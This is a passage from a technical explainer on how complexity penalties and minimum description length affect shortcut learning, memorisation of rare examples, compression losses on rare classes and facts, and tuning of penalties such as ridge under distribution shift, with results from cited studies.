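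For each kind of feature, they estimated the model bits by prequential coding, training networks on data in which they had shuffled the other features to make them uninformative. They used a held-out set to estimate the bits needed per example. They then calculated the dataset size at which the rule needing the fewest total bits should change. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on the full images at many dataset sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one the network's accuracy depended on.

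The networks switched features at training set sizes close to those predicted. At the lower edge, they relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful. At the upper edge, they relied on shape most at intermediate sizes, then switched to the watermark as the data increased. Networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and needed more data to switch from shape to the watermark when there were more watermark patterns. Across all configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

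This is good evidence that both edges exist, at least in a small, controlled task. It is weaker evidence that networks choose rules by compressing data, because a prequential estimate assigns a short description length to any feature that a network learns quickly. The theory also predicts the point at which the network should switch to a more accurate feature that it learns more slowly, and that prediction could have been wrong.

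Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats the features as separate and has the learner switch abruptly between them, whereas the trained networks switched gradually and could use two features at once. They also note that real tasks usually have many partly reliable features that interact. Because the prequential estimates require so much training, they used only toy images and small networks with two hidden layers.

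The noisy-feature experiment of Shah and colleagues suggests another limit. The linear feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so it had an excess of 0.1 bits per example, and an ideal compressor with enough data would have switched to the slabs. The networks didn't, although they had enough data to learn the slabs on their own. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites a finding by Hermann and colleagues that the features a network uses depend on both how reliably they indicate the label and how easily the network can extract them from the input. A network that has found an easily extracted feature may never find a better one that is harder to extract.

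*When Data Imbalance Helps* also proposes how a model might stop relying on the shortcut. Once the shortcut fits most of the examples, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the few that contradict it contribute a larger share. In a sufficiently capable model, this may be enough to overcome the preference for the shortcut, so a training set dominated by examples that agree with it could sometimes help. In the noisy-feature experiment, the networks seem to have memorised most of the contradicting examples instead, since their training accuracy was above 98%.

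### More varied training data

Under the formula for total bits, a remedy has to change the model bits or excess bits of at least one rule, or remove a rule from the candidates. Training on more varied environments raises the shortcut's excess bits because the shortcut is wrong more often. If its excess in the invented example doubles to 0.60, the robust rule starts to need fewer total bits than the shortcut at about 1,600 examples instead of 3,600.

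Marty and colleagues argue for this remedy, but they tested it only by changing how reliable the colour was. If the digit's shape determines the label, making the colour right 80% of the time instead of 90% raises the colour rule's excess from 0.47 to 0.72 bits, so the switch to shape should come with about two thirds as many examples. The experiment confirmed the direction of this effect. They didn't test adding many new environments to a realistic dataset.

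Variety may do less against a network that recognises the watermarks. Balancing the two environments made colour useless by itself, but such a network could still exploit it. Adding more patterns to each environment did help in this case, because it made the environment-specific rule longer to describe.

Pretraining on varied data may also change the comparison, by teaching the model features such as the shape of a bird before fine-tuning, so that rules using them take fewer bits to describe. If this cut the robust rule from 1,000 bits to 300, the lower edge would fall from 3,600 examples to 800. But Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to reduce the data needed to learn complex rules in general, which could include the environment-specific rule. If that rule's description shrank to 5,000 bits, the upper edge would fall from 380,000 examples to 94,000.

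### Hiding irrelevant input

Designers can remove parts of the input that they know are irrelevant to the correct answer. A model that sees only the bird, cut out of the photograph, can't use the background. Yang and colleagues study this remedy for language models that work through problems in steps.

In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its steps into one text, and everything written so far can influence the next token. A recursive model instead opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. Chain of thought can imitate the recursive procedure with little added description length, so the two have similar guarantees on the training distribution. But the recursive model can't use rules that depend on text outside the current context.

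The main theorem concerns a task in which the correct next token depends only on this visible context. If a rule that takes the full text as input fits the training data and is strictly shorter than every rule that fits the data using only the visible context, then the shorter rule's answers must depend on irrelevant text.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shorter rule gave the same answer on every training example when everything outside the visible context was deleted. It would then fit all the data using only the visible context, yet be shorter than the shortest rule that does so, which is impossible. So for at least one training example, the rule is right when given the full text and wrong when given only the visible context. The converse doesn't hold, because a rule can depend on irrelevant text without being shorter, for instance if training breaks a tie in its favour.

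They trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)), keeping only the last digit of each result, so the answer here is 1. Both kinds of model had the same design and learned from the same expressions. In the length experiment, the models trained only on problems whose full working took up to 595 tokens. The table gives final-answer accuracy at selected lengths.

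| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit at random would be right 10% of the time, so chain of thought soon became useless on longer problems. The recursive model did worse on the longest problems partly because some of its separate contexts were also longer than any in training. On the problems in the last row without such contexts, its accuracy was 85.0%.

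These results don't show that a shortcut was responsible. The transformers learned separate weights for each position in the text, and the weights for positions that occur only in longer workings got no training. This may have hurt the chain-of-thought model whatever rule it had learned, while the recursive model mostly stayed within positions seen in training.

A further experiment by Yang and colleagues addresses this doubt. They planted six different shortcuts in the training problems and made them misleading in the test. In one, a value from deep inside the working always equalled the final answer during training. The chain-of-thought model had perfect accuracy while this held. When it stopped holding, accuracy fell to 7.0%, and the model gave the planted value as its answer in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, was right 87.3% of the time. Across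 the six shortcuts, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3% and 14.7% in the test, and the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

The experiments with planted shortcuts are strong evidence that hiding text can prevent a model from relying on it. They don't show how often such shortcuts arise naturally, because the researchers designed them to agree with the answer throughout training. Hiding text also requires knowing in advance what is irrelevant. In arithmetic, the structure of the problem determines this, but a doctor reading a scan might need details that a designer would have removed. Even when the designer removes only irrelevant details, the guarantee applies only to subproblems from training that appear in new surroundings.

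### Training several different models

When nobody knows which part of the input is misleading, researchers can train several models that fit the data in different ways. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) does this by penalising similarity between the models' input gradients, which show how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If one model relies mainly on the background of a bird photo, a second model that did the same would have a similar gradient and be penalised, so training may lead it to use the bird instead.

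The penalty thus pushes all but one of the models away from the shortcut, without anyone having to identify it. This also explains why the method could succeed where the ordinary ensembles of Shah and colleagues failed, since nothing pushes independently trained models towards different features. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues reported the best results at the time on visual recognition with biased data and on generalisation across visual domains, and a later version of the method needed fewer models.

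Someone still has to choose among the models, and the training data isn't enough to do so if several fit it equally well. The paper acknowledges that generalising to other sources requires information beyond independent examples from one source. It suggests using data from several training environments, or counterfactual examples such as the same bird on a different background. A small set of such examples may be enough to choose a model, even if it would be too small to train one.

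### Strong penalties and the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues changed the training objective itself. They divided the Waterbirds images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average training loss on group g).

A model that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds on land. These make up only 1.2% of the images, so they hardly affect the average loss, but their loss can determine the score under the worst-group objective. In the cost formula, this objective raises the shortcut's excess without requiring new data.

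The worst-group objective isn't enough for a large network, because the network can fit every training image. One way to do so is to use the background and memorise the exceptions. Identifying one image among 4,795 takes about 12 bits, so listing all 56 waterbirds on land takes fewer than 700. The loss on every group is then close to zero, so the objective has little left to improve, but the network still fails on new waterbirds on land.

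The researchers therefore combined the objective with a much stronger L2 penalty, up to 10,000 times the usual value, so the networks could no longer memorise everything. They also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men.

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
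|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group loss, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Average loss, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group loss, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| The same, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

All these figures are accuracies on test images. With the ordinary objective, the strong penalty made accuracy on the worst group much lower on Waterbirds, as expected if a higher λ increases the data needed to reject a shortcut. The same penalty helped when training minimised the worst-group loss, because the network then had to use its limited capacity on a rule that worked for every group.

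The adjustment in the last row adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples, where C is a tuned constant. This term is larger for small groups, which have larger generalisation gaps, so training fits them more closely. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

A simpler alternative is to sample all the groups equally often. In a separate comparison with more extensive tuning, this gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, against 91.4% for the worst-group objective. In a language task, a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the shortcut was to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. Equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training on this task, and strengthening the L2 penalty didn't help either, but stopping training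 early did. With early stopping, the worst-group objective raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7%.

This is the most thoroughly tested of the remedies here on photographs and ordinary language, though the experiments date from 2019 and use much smaller models than today's. Its main drawback is that someone has to label the groups in the training data, and so has to suspect the shortcut beforehand. Supplementary results from Sagawa and colleagues suggest that imperfect groups can still work. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) points out that methods without such labels rely on assumptions about the misleading features and the learner's inductive bias. A common assumption is that the network learns the misleading feature most easily, but the experiments with faint pixels and watermarks show that this can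 be false.

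## What complexity penalties cost on rare cases

A complexity penalty can make a model choose a misleading rule, or drop a correct one that applies too rarely to justify its description length. The model's average error may fall at the same time, because the penalty also removes noise from its answers to common inputs.

### A correct pattern that isn't worth storing

Suppose a pattern occurs once in 10,000 inputs and takes 40 bits to store. A model that has stored it gives the right answer eight times as much probability, which saves 3 bits per occurrence. In 100,000 training examples, the pattern occurs about 10 times, for a saving of about 30 bits. Storing it would lengthen the total description by about 10 bits, so the MDL principle favours leaving it out. If the model then answers 10 million queries, the pattern comes up about 1,000 times, and encoding the right answers takes about 3,000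 more bits than if the pattern had been stored.

The MDL calculation doesn't include the number of queries in deployment. Only more training data would change the result. The pattern becomes worth storing at about 133,000 training examples, or about 667,000 with a penalty strength of λ = 5.

There is good reason to require more than 30 bits of savings. By the reasoning behind the Occam bound, a false pattern has at most a 2^(−30) chance of saving 30 bits by luck. But there can be up to 2^40 patterns with 40-bit descriptions, so up to 1,024 false ones could be expected to do as well as the real one. The penalty excludes these false patterns, but it also excludes the real one.

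Omitting the rule hardly affects the average loss. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that lowers the loss by Δ bits on a share π of inputs lowers the average by about π × Δ, which here is 0.0003 bits. If the same penalty lowers the loss by 0.01 bits per example by suppressing noise elsewhere, the average falls by 0.0097 bits while the loss on the rare inputs rises by about 3 bits.

In ridge regression, the penalty shrinks a feature's weight gradually more as the feature gets rarer. If a feature equals 1 on n training examples and 0 on the rest, and is orthogonal to the other features, it keeps a fraction n/(n + λ) of the weight it would have without the penalty. With λ = 10, a feature that appears 10,000 times keeps 99.9% of its weight, one that appears 10 times keeps half, and one that appears once keeps 9%.

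### Why accuracy can require memorising single examples

A distribution is long-tailed if rare kinds of input together make up a substantial share of it. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles and in many settings, and most of the combinations are rare. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that near-optimal accuracy on such data requires memorising single examples, including some that turn out to be useless. He measures how far training memorises the label of example i by

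P(correct on i after training on all examples) − P(correct on i after training on all examples except i).

Feldman assumes that the data consist of many subgroups whose members share a label. The learning algorithm has information about how common subgroups tend to be, but not about which ones are common. For many subgroups, the rest of the data don't reveal the label, so the algorithm needs a training example from the subgroup. The argument also requires that fitting this example makes the model more likely to be right about the subgroup's other members. Feldman proves that this holds for certain linear classifiers with many input features, and thinks it likely for deep networks.

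The argument turns on singletons, training examples that are the only ones from their subgroup. If the labels are correct, any learning algorithm satisfies

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a subgroup, and the averages run over the frequencies the learner considers possible. The probability of drawing a subgroup exactly once is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), and the factor of n cancels. So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once, which is also the share of new inputs the learner may get wrong by ignoring that example.

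Feldman calculates τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is at least about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. The subgroups these singletons come from account for about 8% of new inputs. If a learner ignores the singletons and guesses among ten equally common classes for those inputs, its error is about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15%. If no subgroup had a frequency near 1/n, ignoring singletons would barely increase the error.

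The learner can't memorise only the useful singletons. In a version of one of Feldman's examples, half of all inputs come from 5,000 subgroups with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each, and the other half come from 50 million subgroups with a frequency of 1 in 100 million each. A training set of 10,000 examples then contains about 1,840 singletons from the more frequent subgroups and 5,000 from the rarer ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds. With yes/no labels, ignoring all the singletons adds about 9 percentage points to the error, whereas memorising those from the rarer subgroups does almost no harm, because these subgroups hardly ever appear again.

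Generalisation bounds are a poor guide to how much to memorise in this situation. Feldman points out that a bound that ignores the likely frequencies must hold even if every singleton is useless. A designer who relied on such a bound would fit no singletons.

Feldman's conclusion differs from that of the MDL example because the two make different assumptions about how far to trust rare evidence. In the MDL example, ten occurrences leave real doubt about whether the pattern is an accident. Feldman assumes that a singleton's observed label is more likely to be right than any other. When labels are noisy, he multiplies the extra error from ignoring a singleton by the gap between the probabilities of the observed label and the next most likely one. If a yes/no label has a 60% chance of being right, the gap is 0.2, so the extra error falls by four fifths. When a mislabelled example belongs to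 a common subgroup, the model can learn the right label from the other examples, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such examples in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, because retraining without each example separately would have taken millions of runs. Each example was therefore missing from the training data of about 600 networks. They compared these with the other 1,400 to estimate how far the networks memorised that example and how much it affected their predictions on each test image.

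About 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised examples therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

The theory also predicts that some test images should depend on a single training example. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of training and test images in which the networks had memorised the training image, and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike to a human eye. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 1,462 images are only 2.9% of the test set.

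*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how well some of the theoretical settings represent typical datasets. The benefit of memorisation could also be larger than the theory implies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle inputs that combine features of those examples.

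### Weight decay across classes

Feldman treats regularisation as a limit on memorisation, because a penalised learner fits an unusual example only if doing so reduces the training loss by more than it increases the complexity penalty. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ImageNet networks with different strengths of weight decay and averaged the results over 20 runs. As decay increased, accuracy rose for some classes and fell for others.

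For each class, researchers also tested the hypothesis that weight decay had raised accuracy. At 95% confidence, they could reject it for 30.3% of classes in ResNet-50, 17.1% in DenseNet-121 and 78.8% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, all of which are image networks. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the lack of benefit therefore extended to most classes.

The paper's most striking result comes from data augmentation (altering training inputs to create variety), not weight decay. Accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% when the researchers trained on random crops of the images. Some crops kept only 8% of the picture, which is enough to recognise some objects but not others. Leaving the harmed classes uncropped didn't restore their accuracy, because training on the other classes still shaped the shared network. Exempting a few classes from weight decay would have a similar problem, since it would slightly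 weaken the decay for every class.

These results show that the best penalty strength differs between classes, and that a single setting chosen for average performance will suit some of them badly. They don't show that weight decay harms classes because those classes are rare, since ImageNet's classes have broadly similar numbers of training images.

### What pruned networks forget

Pruning removes weights from a network by setting them to zero. Like quantisation, it shortens the network's description, usually with little loss of average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning and also quantised ordinary networks after training. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than the average.

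| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the figures for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning are weak evidence of uneven effects across classes. Heavier pruning clearly had uneven effects. The relative losses were also concentrated in fewer classes than the gains and were much larger on average.

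Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, but they compare 8-bit weights with 90% pruning, which reduced average accuracy far more. At the same average accuracy of 76.46%, 8-bit weights affected more classes than pruning did. Quantisation does better when the two methods are compared by storage. Using 8-bit weights instead of 32-bit ones saves 75% of the space. Pruning 70% of the weights saves at most 70% and affected three times as many classes as 8-bit weights did.

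They also identified the images whose most common prediction changed after pruning. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test set. The unpruned networks were right on only 39.8% of them, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. This gap is partly expected, because a small change to a network is most likely to flip predictions that were nearly tied.

In a study with 85 participants, people judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images affected by pruning, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 9% of the others. So pruning seems to have removed some useful distinctions, as well as answers for images that had no clear correct label.

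### Groups of equal size

A learner can also leave out a pattern because it is complex and takes too many bits to store, not only because it is rare and saves too few. The learner may therefore miss a group's complicated patterns even if that group supplies as many examples as any other.

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a separate network on each of two groups of equal size and measured the difference in accuracy. Then they trained one network on both groups and measured the difference again. The amplification factor is the second difference divided by the first, so a value above 1 means that training on the groups together widened the gap.

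On tasks built from CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 had a factor of 1.19 ± 0.12. LeNet, an older and simpler network, had a factor of 0.84 ± 0.04, but it was less accurate overall and may have been too simple to learn either group well. Widening ResNet-18 lowered its factor to nearly 1. Stopping training early made the factor worse, which fits the idea that networks tend to learn simple functions first.

Weight decay made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers. The amplification therefore seems to have come from the network's implicit preferences rather than the explicit penalty. Penalising the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the input brought the amplification factor below 1 at every setting they tried.

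They found a similar effect in photographs of faces. After balancing the data by annotated race and matching the ages in each group, they trained ResNet-18 to estimate age. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled as black, and in all but one comparison with another group, the gap was wider than predicted from training on each group separately. Joint training had the opposite effect for faces labelled as white. In a collection of household objects, joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and the others. These are case studies of particular networks, so the direction of the effect could differ elsewhere, but they show that equal group sizes don't guarantee equal treatment.

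### Rare facts in language models

Language models also retain rare facts less reliably than common ones. According to the 2026 survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, learning a rare fact often takes disproportionately more data, and models that lack the fact often make up an answer.

Weight decay may make models more likely to forget rare facts. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Bordt and colleagues that it can cause models to forget individual benchmark questions seen during pretraining. A likely reason is that decay makes old updates fade, and stronger decay makes them fade sooner. A fact that appears only once produces no new updates to replace the faded ones, as common facts do.

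Training on other text, as well as decay, can cause a model to forget a memorised sequence. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found this in the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, and use it to explain why models need many copies of some sequences to retain them.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether compression removes rare facts first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions about well-known and obscure subjects before and after pruning, quantisation and layer removal. Compressed models were generally still more accurate on the well-known subjects. But on one of the two question sets, accuracy fell by a smaller proportion on obscure subjects than on well-known ones in nearly every configuration. The other set showed the same tendency less consistently. The paper concludes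 that its results don't support the idea that compression systematically erases rare knowledge faster.

Part of the explanation may be that the original models answered few questions about obscure subjects correctly. Those answers may have been unusually well learned, or easy to guess. The size of the gap also depends on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45% on well-known subjects and from 20% to 16% on obscure ones, the losses are 15 and 4 percentage points, but 25% and 20% of the original accuracy. The compressed model still gets 84% of the questions about obscure subjects wrong.

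*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small language models that had been aggressively quantised still wrote rare words but could no longer define them, while models with 8 to 9 billion parameters were robust. The loss also depends on the compression method. The paper cites a comparison of six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, in which 4-bit quantisation reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while pruning 75% of the weights reduced it by up to 48%.

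One possible remedy is to store rare knowledge separately. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) combines a language model with a large bank of extra parameters. For each text, the model fetches a small, relevant part of the bank. Training updates each part mainly on related documents, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite the knowledge stored there.

### When less memorisation is better

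Memorising rare examples also means memorising errors. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that mislabelled examples can be statistically indistinguishable from useful members of rare subgroups, and that many memorised examples have no significant effect on any test input. If a large share of the labels are wrong, a penalty that blocks memorisation may improve accuracy even on rare cases.

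Privacy is another reason to limit memorisation. An attacker may be able to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to extract secrets from a language model. Differential privacy protects against this by limiting how much any single example can change the distribution of models that training produces. Feldman proves that this also limits the memorisation of labels, which lowers accuracy on long-tailed data. He cites a 2017 study in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Better methods may close part of the gap, but on his account some of it is unavoidable, and the loss of accuracy can be greater for smaller groups.

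Removing specific memorised content might do less damage than limiting memorisation in general. Eichin and colleagues removed memorised sequences from a trained model by changing a small set of influential parameters, but this approach requires knowing which sequences to remove.

Penalties can also help the groups on which a model performs worst. In the Waterbirds experiments, a very strong L2 penalty helped the worst group, but only when training minimised that group's loss. Bell and Sagun's gradient penalty narrowed the gap between groups. The effect of a penalty on rare cases depends on what it penalises and on the training objective used with it.

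### Finding losses that the average hides

Designers usually choose a penalty's strength by comparing models' average error on a validation set. A set of 10,000 examples contains the pattern from the MDL example once on average, and has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 bit between examples, the average loss has a standard error of 0.01 bits, more than 30 times the effect of a model leaving the pattern out. Comparing two models on the same examples removes some of this noise, but it can't measure the effect of a pattern that the set doesn't contain.

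Average accuracy can hide large losses even in classes that are well represented. If accuracy falls by 22 percentage points in one of 1,000 equally common classes, the average falls by only 0.022 points, which small gains elsewhere can outweigh. Perplexity can hide losses too. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites the LLM-KICK benchmark, which showed that compressed language models can lose substantial knowledge with a negligible change in perplexity.

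Reporting accuracy separately for each class or group reveals such losses if the groups are known. Training several models at each setting, as Hooker and colleagues did, helps because accuracy on a small group can vary a lot between runs. If a rare pattern is known, people can deliberately collect test cases that contain it. With 400 cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 4 million inputs if the pattern appears once in every 10,000.

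Unknown patterns are harder to test for. One approach is to compare a simpler model with a more complex one and examine the inputs where they disagree. Hooker and colleagues point out that their version of this test needs no labels, so it can run on inputs from deployment and select a manageable number for people to check.

More data can help a badly served group once someone has identified it. In the face experiments, Bell and Sagun added extra images labelled as black until that group was about 1.6 times as large as the others, which narrowed the gap with every other group. Sampling the existing images twice as often narrowed it less. The MDL example suggests why new images helped more. Counting each of the ten occurrences twice raises the apparent saving from 30 bits to 60, so the learner stores the pattern, but the repeats add no evidence that it is real. The learner would store an accidental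 pattern just as easily, whereas new examples would probably show that it was accidental.

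## When deployment is more complex than the training environment

When designers tune a complexity penalty on held-out data, the strength they choose is an estimate of how much structure a model can learn from the training environment with the number of examples available. A strong penalty does best when most of the extra detail that a more complex model would fit is noise, and the best penalty gets weaker as more of that detail is structure worth fitting. The chosen strength carries over to deployment only if deployment has the same structure. Designers can't use the held-out data to check this, because it comes from the training environment too.

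### What the best ridge penalty depends on

Ridge regression, as described earlier, keeps a fraction d²/(d² + λ) of an estimated weight, where d² is the spread of the training inputs in that direction. If the true weight is w and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error of the estimate is

(λ²w² + σ²d²) / (d² + λ)².

The first term comes from shrinking the signal and the second from noise. For a single direction, the error is smallest when the penalty is λ = σ²/w², the ratio of noise to signal. This value doesn't depend on d², the spread of the inputs.

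The spread matters again when many directions share one λ. An error in a weight harms predictions more when the inputs vary more in that direction, so tuning favours the penalty that suits the directions with the most variation. Suppose we have 100 training examples and a noise variance of 10. Twenty features each have a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a true weight of 5. In deployment, this last feature varies as much as the others. The table gives the expected squared prediction error, excluding noise in the outcomes.

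| Source of new examples | λ = 8.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 2.02 | 2.06 |
| Deployment | 21.9 | 9.1 |

The best penalty is about 8.5 for the training distribution and about 0.4 for deployment. A held-out test on the training distribution would barely distinguish them, because their errors differ by 0.03 and the outcomes have a noise variance of 10. In deployment, however, the error with a penalty of 8.5 is more than double the error with 0.4.

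This happens because the neglected feature has an unusually large weight. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that the problem disappears if the true weights are random and equally large on average in every direction. With p features and n examples, and with the squared error averaged over the examples, the best penalty is then

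λ = (p/n) / SNR,

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the expected sum of the squared weights divided by the noise variance. The formula doesn't contain the spread of the inputs in deployment, so a penalty tuned on the training distribution remains the best one when only that spread changes. Patil and colleagues warn that such evenly spread signals are generally unrealistic.

Their analysis also treats noise separately from complexity. If outcomes are noisier in deployment than in training, the error rises by the same amount at every λ, so the best penalty doesn't change. Higher error in deployment therefore doesn't by itself show that the penalty was too strong.

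### When the best penalty is negative

Patil and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. Under covariate shift, the inputs have a different distribution in deployment, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Under regression shift, the relation changes. Either shift can make the best penalty negative, which means training should reward large weights.

Regression shift is the simpler case. Suppose there is one feature with d² = 100, the data have almost no noise, and the true weight in deployment is twice the weight in training. The best estimate for deployment is twice the unpenalised one. A ridge penalty λ multiplies the unpenalised estimate by d²/(d² + λ), which equals 2 when λ = −50. Patil and colleagues computed a similar case with half as many features as examples and weights that doubled in deployment. The best penalty was positive for the training distribution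 and negative for the deployment distribution.

Covariate shift can make the best ridge penalty λ negative only when there are more features than examples. In that case, ridge regression with λ = 0 picks the minimum-norm fit, which already shrinks the weights. A negative λ removes some of this shrinkage but increases variance. The penalty can't be too negative, because the estimate grows without bound as λ approaches −d², where d is the smallest nonzero singular value of the training data.

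They also tried ridge regression on MNIST, predicting a digit's value from its image, and removed more and more digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. The best penalty depends on how the signal in deployment lines up with what the model learned. It doesn't depend simply on how complex deployment looks, since removing digits makes the test set less varied, if anything.

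In the setting Patil and colleagues study, tuning the penalty for the deployment source ensures that more training data never makes the predictions worse, however large the shift. But this result concerns the ideal penalty, and they leave open how to find it from data. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) also distinguishes tuning on the original source from tuning on the shifted one. Its simulations show similar behaviour with and without a shift as long as the tuning uses the shifted source. In practice, that requires labelled examples from deployment.

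### The marginal likelihood

Bayesian methods and MDL seem to make tuning unnecessary, since they set the penalty for complexity from the training data alone. The usual Bayesian score is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model would produce the training data with parameters drawn at random from the prior. This score automatically favours simplicity, because a flexible model can produce many different datasets and so must assign each of them a low probability.

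The score is also a product of predictions:

p(data | model) = p(first example) × p(second | first) × p(third | first two) × …

The negative logarithm of a model's marginal likelihood is the length of a prequential code whose predictor averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they explain the earlier examples. Choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood is therefore a form of minimum description length (MDL) selection.

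Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object that this score measures how well the prior predicted the data, whereas a designer wants to know how well the trained model will predict new data. Making the prior on a parameter 1,024 times wider worsens the score by about ten bits, even if a few examples are enough to determine the parameter and later predictions hardly change.

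A sum of waves of nine frequencies illustrates this. One candidate model allowed all nine frequencies and another only the lowest three. After about 50 examples, the nine-frequency model predicted the next one better. But its early predictions had been so poor that the three-frequency model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 examples. Between about 50 and 297 examples, choosing the model with the higher marginal likelihood therefore gives one that is too simple even for the training distribution.

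The nine-frequency model did well at every sample size when its prior was changed to give the higher frequencies smaller expected coefficients, as in the true source. The penalty in Wilson's polynomial similarly grew with the order of the term. Both methods require someone to know which terms are likely to be small.

Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 image networks on CIFAR-100 and found that the correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy depended on the prior over the weights. With a narrow prior, which corresponds to strong weight decay, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation became negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. This was partly because the approximation they had to use heavily penalises the number of parameters. Tuning the prior restored a positive correlation for residual networks,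 but a single tuned setting wasn't enough for plain convolutional networks.

Their partial remedy is to score only the predictions made after the model has seen, say, 85 of 100 examples. This score, the conditional marginal likelihood, was highest for the nine-frequency model and correlated positively with accuracy across the image networks, apart from some large, overconfident ones. It works because it is close to a held-out test on data from the same source, so it gives no information about how a model will perform on data from a different source.

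### A worse classifier, however much data arrives

With enough data, choosing models by marginal likelihood identifies the true model if it is among the candidates. Under misspecification, none of the candidates describes the data source correctly. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct such a case, where Bayesian learning and a common two-part version of MDL keep choosing a suboptimal classifier however much data they are given.

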